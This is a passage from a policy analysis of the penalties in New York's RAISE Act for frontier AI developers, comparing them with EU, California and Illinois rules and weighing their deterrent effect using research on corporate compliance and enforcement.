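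The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create for the EU, a duty that New York gave up. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. A developer that fully complied with its own weak safety plan could still be fined in Europe, but not under section 1427. However, breaking the plan is not automatically an infringement in Europe. The Commission would mostly treat the breach as evidence that the developer had not controlled the risk.

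Europe's law may be weaker for models that a company has not released. Its duties depend on a developer placing a model on the European market, so a model that a company only tests internally in the United States might fall outside them. The state laws expressly cover some risks from internal use.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use them, because it had held the powers for only four months and may investigate in private. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

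### One unreported death, four maximum penalties

Suppose that in 2027 thieves steal the weights of a model sold in New York, California, Illinois and the European Union, and someone dies as a result. The developer, which has $20 billion in annual turnover and no earlier violations, learns of the death and never reports it.

| Regime | Maximum for this failure | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
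| New York | $1 million | The developer counts as large, and a judge treats the silence as one violation of the utmost severity |
| California | $1 million | The same |
| Illinois | $1 million | The same, and the reporting duty is already in force |
| European Union | $600 million | The $20 billion is the whole group's worldwide turnover for the preceding financial year, the developer was at least negligent, and the Commission imposes the full 3% |

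All four figures leave out claims under other laws, such as those in California's suit against OpenAI. The three states could each punish the same silence, for a combined maximum of $3 million, or 0.5% of the European maximum. An actual European fine would probably be well below that maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate.

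If the developer then hid a second death, the maximum would rise to $3 million in New York and Illinois, assuming the higher maximum does not require an earlier judgment. The maximum would remain $1 million in California and 3 per cent of turnover in the European Union. If the developer had taken every reasonable care and the report had failed to arrive because of an unforeseeable fault, the Commission could not fine the developer. New York could still seek a penalty, though a judge would probably make it very small.

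## Would these penalties change what a large developer does?

Suppose a large frontier developer ignores the RAISE Act throughout 2027. It files no disclosure statement, publishes no framework, hides one critical safety incident and makes two false statements about the safety of its models. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that it pays its fee assessment, releases no new model and makes no assessment of internal risks, so it owes the state no other documents.

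The DIGIT Office could charge it $1,000 a day for the missing disclosure statement, or $365,000 for the year. The Attorney General could sue over the other four failures. If a later violation counts as "subsequent" without an earlier judgment, the most a judge could order is

$1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million,

and the developer would owe at most $10,365,000 altogether. If a court must already have found an earlier violation, the maximum falls to $4,365,000.

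Under the June 2025 bill's caps, the same four violations would have cost up to $100 million, or up to $40 million if a violation counts as "subsequent" only after an earlier judgment. That bill didn't require a disclosure statement, so the missing filing would not have added a penalty. The comparison assumes that each of the four failures would also have violated the June bill, which had its own list of reportable incidents and required a safety protocol instead of a framework.

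The totals vary considerably depending on how a court counts violations. The lower figure in each range below applies if a violation is "subsequent" only when it follows an earlier judgment. The table excludes the $365,000.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum under the final Act | Maximum with the June 2025 caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two false statements are one violation | 3 | $3–7 million | $30–70 million |
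| Each failure counts once | 4 | $4–10 million | $40–100 million |
| The missing disclosure statement is also a missing document | 5 | $5–13 million | $40–100 million (no such duty) |
| The developer repeats each false statement in three interviews, and all six count | 8 | $8–22 million | $80–220 million |
| The missing framework is a new violation every day | 368 | $368 million–$1.1 billion | $3.7–11 billion |

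A court would probably reject the daily count. Even without it, the maximum penalty under the final Act ranges from $3 million to $22 million depending on how violations are counted, so the lawyers might argue as hard about the count as about what the developer did. A judge who thought the failures were minor could order far less than any of these figures.

### The penalties against revenue

When Hochul signed the bill, Berman and Oberfield called the stakes "modest". John Eden of the law firm BurgherGray wrote in a critical assessment for the firm's clients that a $1 million penalty is "a rounding error, not a deterrent" for the largest developers.

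Revenue figures for the two best-known developers come from press reports and are unaudited. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, whereas the Act uses revenue for the preceding calendar year.

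| Developer | Yearly revenue | $10.4 million (final Act) | $100 million (June 2025 caps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the Act's threshold | $500 million | 2.1%, or about a week of sales | 20%, or 73 days of sales |
| Anthropic | $65 billion, unaudited | 0.016%, or 84 minutes of sales | 0.15%, or 13 hours of sales |
| OpenAI | $70 billion, unaudited | 0.015%, or 78 minutes of sales | 0.14%, or 13 hours of sales |

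Even if each company's true sales were half what the press reported, a year of defying the Act would cost either one less than three hours of sales. For a developer just above the threshold, the maximum penalty under the final Act would be unpleasant but affordable, while a $100 million penalty could have caused a crisis.

Eden also warned that a $1 million penalty might destroy a start-up. That was a reasonable worry about the June text, which could cover small companies that trained models by distillation. But the final Act's main penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

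### Would the power to halt a model have mattered more?

Under the June bill, the Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction. A company with $70 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $190 million a day, so if a judge ordered all its products off the market, it would lose more than $100 million in sales on the first day.

A judge would more likely limit the order to New York. If customers there brought in 5 per cent of sales, the company would lose nearly $10 million a day. In a little over a day, the lost sales would exceed the total penalties the developer in the scenario could owe under the final Act, and in eleven days they would exceed the total under the June caps.

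Even a small risk of a halt would have mattered. Most judges would first order the developer to publish its framework, and would consider stopping a model only if it seemed dangerous or the developer disobeyed. But a 2 per cent chance of a one-week worldwide halt would cost a company of this size about $27 million in expected sales. Removing the injunction clause therefore probably helped OpenAI and Anthropic more than the tenfold cut in the penalty caps.

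The comparison is different for a developer at the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A court would have to stop all its sales for 73 days to cost it $100 million. A judge is unlikely to order that over a missing document, so the cut in the caps probably matters more for this developer.

An injunction would also have stopped the violation, whereas a developer that pays a fine can keep whatever it gains by continuing. The Attorney General may be able to get a similar order under the Executive Law, but no court has yet ruled on this.

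### When breaking the rules pays

Whether a fine deters depends less on the company's revenue than on what it gains from the violation. Braithwaite's inequality can take this into account if *G*, the whole gain from the violation, replaces the cost of complying. A company that looks only at money then complies when

*G* < *p* × *F*.

Breaking the rule is profitable if the company expects to gain more than the break-even amount, *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the state finds out and wins and *F* is the penalty.

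Take a developer whose framework promises that an outside laboratory will finish testing every model before release. The laboratory needs two more weeks, and the developer can make an extra $30 million in profit by not waiting. It releases the model and claims in its transparency report that the tests were complete. It has now broken its framework and made a false statement, for a maximum of $4 million if the second violation counts as subsequent. If the state has a 25 per cent chance of catching it and winning, the break-even gain is

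0.25 × $4 million = $1 million.

The developer makes a net gain of $29 million on average. Under the June caps, the maximum penalty would have been $40 million and the developer would have broken even at a gain of $10 million, so breaking the promise would still have been profitable.

Under the June caps, which put $40 million at stake, the state could have deterred the developer by raising the chance of detection above 75 per cent, for example through yearly audits. The lower caps put only $4 million at stake, so even a developer certain of being caught could pay the full penalty and keep $26 million. They therefore reduce the value of every later improvement in detection, including any evidence New York gets from the Illinois audits.

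The penalties seem much more likely to deter violations of duties that are cheap to perform. Suppose that preparing a disclosure statement costs $50,000 in legal fees. A developer that refuses to file for a year risks a $365,000 penalty, so filing is cheaper on average if the chance of that penalty is above about 14 per cent. The actual chance should be far higher, because the office publishes a list of everyone who has filed. The penalty might still fail to deter a developer with a strong reason to hide its owners.

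Publishing a framework also costs little for a company that already has one. The findings at the start of S8828, in the New York State Senate's text, describe voluntary frameworks as "an industry best practice" among the major developers. The Act's penalties are therefore probably large enough to get companies to publish documents that most of them would produce anyway. But they wouldn't make a company that cares only about money keep an expensive promise.

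The penalties won't deter a developer if the state cannot collect them. Eden argued that if a Chinese developer with no American presence offers its model to New Yorkers, the Attorney General could not practically obtain its records or its money. This may be too pessimistic about foreign companies with paying customers in New York, since they often have American business partners or bank accounts that a court could reach, but it is a fair description of a foreign company that gives its model away.

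### The costs outside the formula

Companies also lose money through bad publicity, lawsuits, departing customers and nervous investors. If *R* stands for these losses, the condition becomes

*G* < *p* × (*F* + *R*).

In the example of the skipped test, if the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the developer must face a total loss of $120 million to be deterred. The state can impose $4 million of that, so *R* would have to be at least $116 million. Most companies would lose less than that over a late report, but a company with $65 billion in revenue could easily lose that much if a court found that it had lied about a test for biological weapons and some of its large customers left.

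Regulators can use publicity deliberately. Allan Fels, who chaired Australia's competition and consumer regulator from 1995 to 2003, announced investigations and lawsuits through the press and television, a practice his critics called trial by media. According to *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), he reasoned that businesses had to fear the regulator and that public support would protect it from lobbying to weaken the law.

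New York's Attorney General could do something similar, because a lawsuit is public. The DIGIT Office is less able to, because the incident reports it receives are confidential. A developer that settles its problems with the office may get no publicity.

Some of the developer's internal records could also become public at trial, and a judgment that it broke its own safety rules would help anyone suing it for negligence. Investors would want to know about both. If the developer were raising billions of dollars, delaying the funding by a few weeks could cost it more than the penalty.

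Nielsen and Parker note in *To What Extent Do Third Parties Influence Business Compliance?* (2008) that scholars increasingly think third parties can sometimes be more effective than regulators at pressing companies to comply. Large AI developers sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which can demand safety commitments in their contracts and leave if the developer breaks them.

*R* is not always large. The figure near $70 billion for OpenAI appeared about two months after the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, so customers had evidently not left in large numbers. The RAISE Act was not in force then, so the publicity did not depend on it. The Act increases *R* only when it reveals something the public would not otherwise have learned, or leads a court to find that an accusation is true.

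### A fine for late parents

The formula assumes that a larger penalty increases compliance, or at least never reduces it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a well-known experiment that contradicts this. The researchers recorded how often parents came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres, but not at the other four. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. Twelve weeks later, the researchers cancelled the fine and kept recording late arrivals for another four weeks.

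At the six centres with a fine, late arrivals by parents rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine applied, and to nearly 19 after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 a week to about 8. These averages are calculated from the published figures.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. In the first, parents may have feared a serious penalty, such as losing their child's place, because their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. In the second, the fine changed a social norm. Parents had felt that they should not take advantage of a teacher's patience, but once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted.

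The first explanation fits section 1427 well. A developer that did not know how New York would respond if it broke its framework now knows that the Act's own penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. But the Act also preserves the state's powers under other laws, and a developer cannot be sure how far those go. If the explanation is right, some of that uncertainty is useful to the Attorney General, and she would be unwise to promise never to seek more than the caps.

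The second explanation probably applies best to the disclosure statement. A developer could come to treat $1,000 a day as the price of not naming its owners. It would find it much harder to treat a penalty for lying about safety that way, because the penalty comes with a public judgment that it lied, and no company wants to be seen paying to lie.

We can learn almost nothing about AI developers from the size of the effect. The parents were certain to be caught, each decision was trivial, and nobody outside the centre knew or cared. A large developer's lawyers had worked out the penalties it could face before the law took effect. Gneezy and Rustichini also expected that a large enough fine would have worked. The experiment is a reason to doubt very small penalties more than penalties in general. In a related experiment, people paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence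 test did worse than people offered no payment per answer.

### A survey of Australian companies

Evidence about real companies comes from a survey that 999 large Australian businesses answered between mid-2004 and mid-2005. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) looked for tit-for-tat enforcement in the companies' accounts of how the competition regulator had treated them during investigations. Under this strategy, which comes from Ayres and Braithwaite, a regulator gets tougher when a company resists and relents when it cooperates.

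The study found little evidence that regulators follow the enforcement pyramid in practice. Where they did, it found slight evidence that companies behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A different approach, built on dialogue and repairing harm, had clearer effects on attitudes but not on behaviour. The study is therefore only weak support for the pyramid, partly because regulators seldom follow it.

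In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen used the same survey to ask what companies thought of the regulator. Companies that saw it as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and attitudes, but only a minority saw it that way. A company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the regulator.

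This survey is closer to New York's situation than the day-care centres are, because it covered large companies facing a regulator that could take them to court. But the companies described their own conduct, and a company that already takes compliance seriously may be more inclined to call a regulator fair. The Australian regulator had also spent years winning well-publicised cases, whereas New York's AI officials have not yet brought one under the Act.

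Tit-for-tat might be easier with only a handful of developers. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that inspectors treated comparable cases differently and came across as more coercive than they intended. A small team in New York that deals with the same few companies every quarter should be more consistent. But it may still come across as more coercive than it intends, because a developer's lawyers could take a friendly question as the first step towards a lawsuit.

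### What reviews of the research found

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 measurements from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It compared new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

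An earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), reports the numbers behind this pattern as correlations from −1 to 1, where a positive number means less crime.

| Approach, measured on companies | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishments alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policies alone | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
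| Several approaches together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combination has an effect clearly different from zero, and that effect is small. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for just over 1 per cent of the differences between companies. For regulatory policies, eight other studies that compared groups of companies found a strong effect in the desired direction, so the result depended heavily on the method. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, which suggests the true effects may be smaller still. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, an organisation that grades such reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

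Nearly half of the measurements in the 2014 review were about pollution, and most of the rest were about financial offences. Few of the underlying studies described the companies well enough to test whether size mattered. This research is not enough to predict how a company with $65 billion in revenue would respond to a $1 million penalty for breaking a safety plan it wrote itself.

The reviews provide little support for the idea that heavier punishment alone would make companies obey, so restoring the $10 million and $30 million caps without other changes might achieve less than the sponsors of the June bill hoped. Schell-Busey and colleagues thought the most promising policies were consistent inspections with some education or cooperation, and a mixture of interventions. New York can educate developers through the office's guidance and punish them through the Attorney General, but the Act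 does not provide for inspections.

### New York's powers on the enforcement pyramid

The table matches New York's powers to the levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, starting at the base, and shows how many levels the Act leaves empty.

| Level | What New York has | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The DIGIT Office can issue guidance and contact the developer, which does not have to answer | Yes, informally |
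| Formal warning | Officials can write a letter, but the Act gives it no legal effect; the nearest thing is the notice before a penalty hearing on filings or fees | Mostly empty |
| Civil penalty | The office can charge $1,000 a day for filing failures and collect an amount equal to unpaid fees; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million and then $3 million in court | Yes |
| Criminal penalty | The Act creates no crimes | Empty |
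| Suspending a licence | The Act creates no licence; a court order under another law might have a similar effect | Empty |
| Revoking a licence | The same | Empty |

Almost all of the Act's formal power is at one level, and two bodies share it. According to Black and Baldwin (2007), several bodies often share regulatory enforcement and struggle to coordinate. In New York, a developer could answer the office's questions for months without the Attorney General, who can seek the larger penalties, knowing about it.

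The lack of any sanction beyond civil penalties matters most for the developer in the scenario, because once it decides it can afford $10 million, the Act contains nothing worse. The lack of a warning stage matters less, since the office could routinely send a written notice with a deadline before it refers a case. The notice would have no legal force of its own, but it would make it harder for the developer to claim later that it had acted in good faith.

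### The case for modest penalties

Supporters of the final Act can reply that it is mainly a disclosure law, and that a state can get a company to publish a document without threatening a $30 million fine. The legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency". If a developer publishes a poor framework, its customers, its employees and other governments can respond, so the state does not have to impose every consequence itself.

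This is a good defence of the penalties for missing documents. It is weaker for false statements, because outsiders cannot respond sensibly to wrong information. It is weakest for the duty to follow the framework, which is a rule about conduct. In the example of the skipped test, the public needed the developer to run the test, and a truthful announcement that it had not done so would not have made the model safer.

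Supporters can also argue that heavy penalties discourage reporting. Suppose a developer realises it is five days late in reporting an incident. If it reports now, a judge will order it to pay a tenth of the cap. If it hides the incident, there is a 5 per cent chance that the state will find out and a judge will order it to pay the whole cap. With a $1 million cap, reporting costs $100,000 and hiding the incident costs $50,000 on average, so hiding it saves $50,000. With a $10 million cap, the costs are $1 million and $500,000, so hiding it saves $500,000.

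The developer saves money by staying silent in both cases, but the saving rises from $50,000 to $500,000. A manager who would give up $50,000 to do the right thing may hesitate to give up $500,000. A high cap could also make the developer's lawyers argue harder that an event was not reportable, since a report can help the state prove that the developer violated its framework.

The state could solve much of this without low caps by treating developers leniently if they report late but voluntarily. If the developer expected to pay only 2 per cent of the cap for a late report, reporting would be cheaper than silence at either cap. The Attorney General "may" sue but does not have to, so she could announce such a policy herself. The Act already offers some leniency. A developer can amend a report it filed in a hurry, and it has a defence if an inaccurate statement about catastrophic risk was reasonable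 and made in good faith. Eden had criticised the earlier text for offering no such protection to developers reporting within seventy-two hours.

A regulator that punishes small failures harshly can also lose the goodwill of companies that are trying to comply. One Australian lawyer told Parker that the competition regulator had discouraged compliance by suing over minor infringements to send a message to other companies. A New York official who sought millions of dollars over a badly formatted transparency report might get the same reaction.

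Braithwaite, who helped design the enforcement pyramid, has come to argue for the least punishment that will work. In a 2018 essay, he accepts that the evidence for deterrence is thin, but thinks deterrence can push offenders towards other measures that work better. A fine might, for example, persuade an AI developer to accept an outside monitor in a settlement.

But in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022), he combines mild punishment with very wide responsibility. Following the legal scholar Brent Fisse, he wants everyone who was responsible to be held to account, including individual executives, divisions of the company and its auditors. New York has adopted only the mild punishment. Section 1427 penalises only the large frontier developer, so an executive who orders staff to hide an incident faces no penalty under it.
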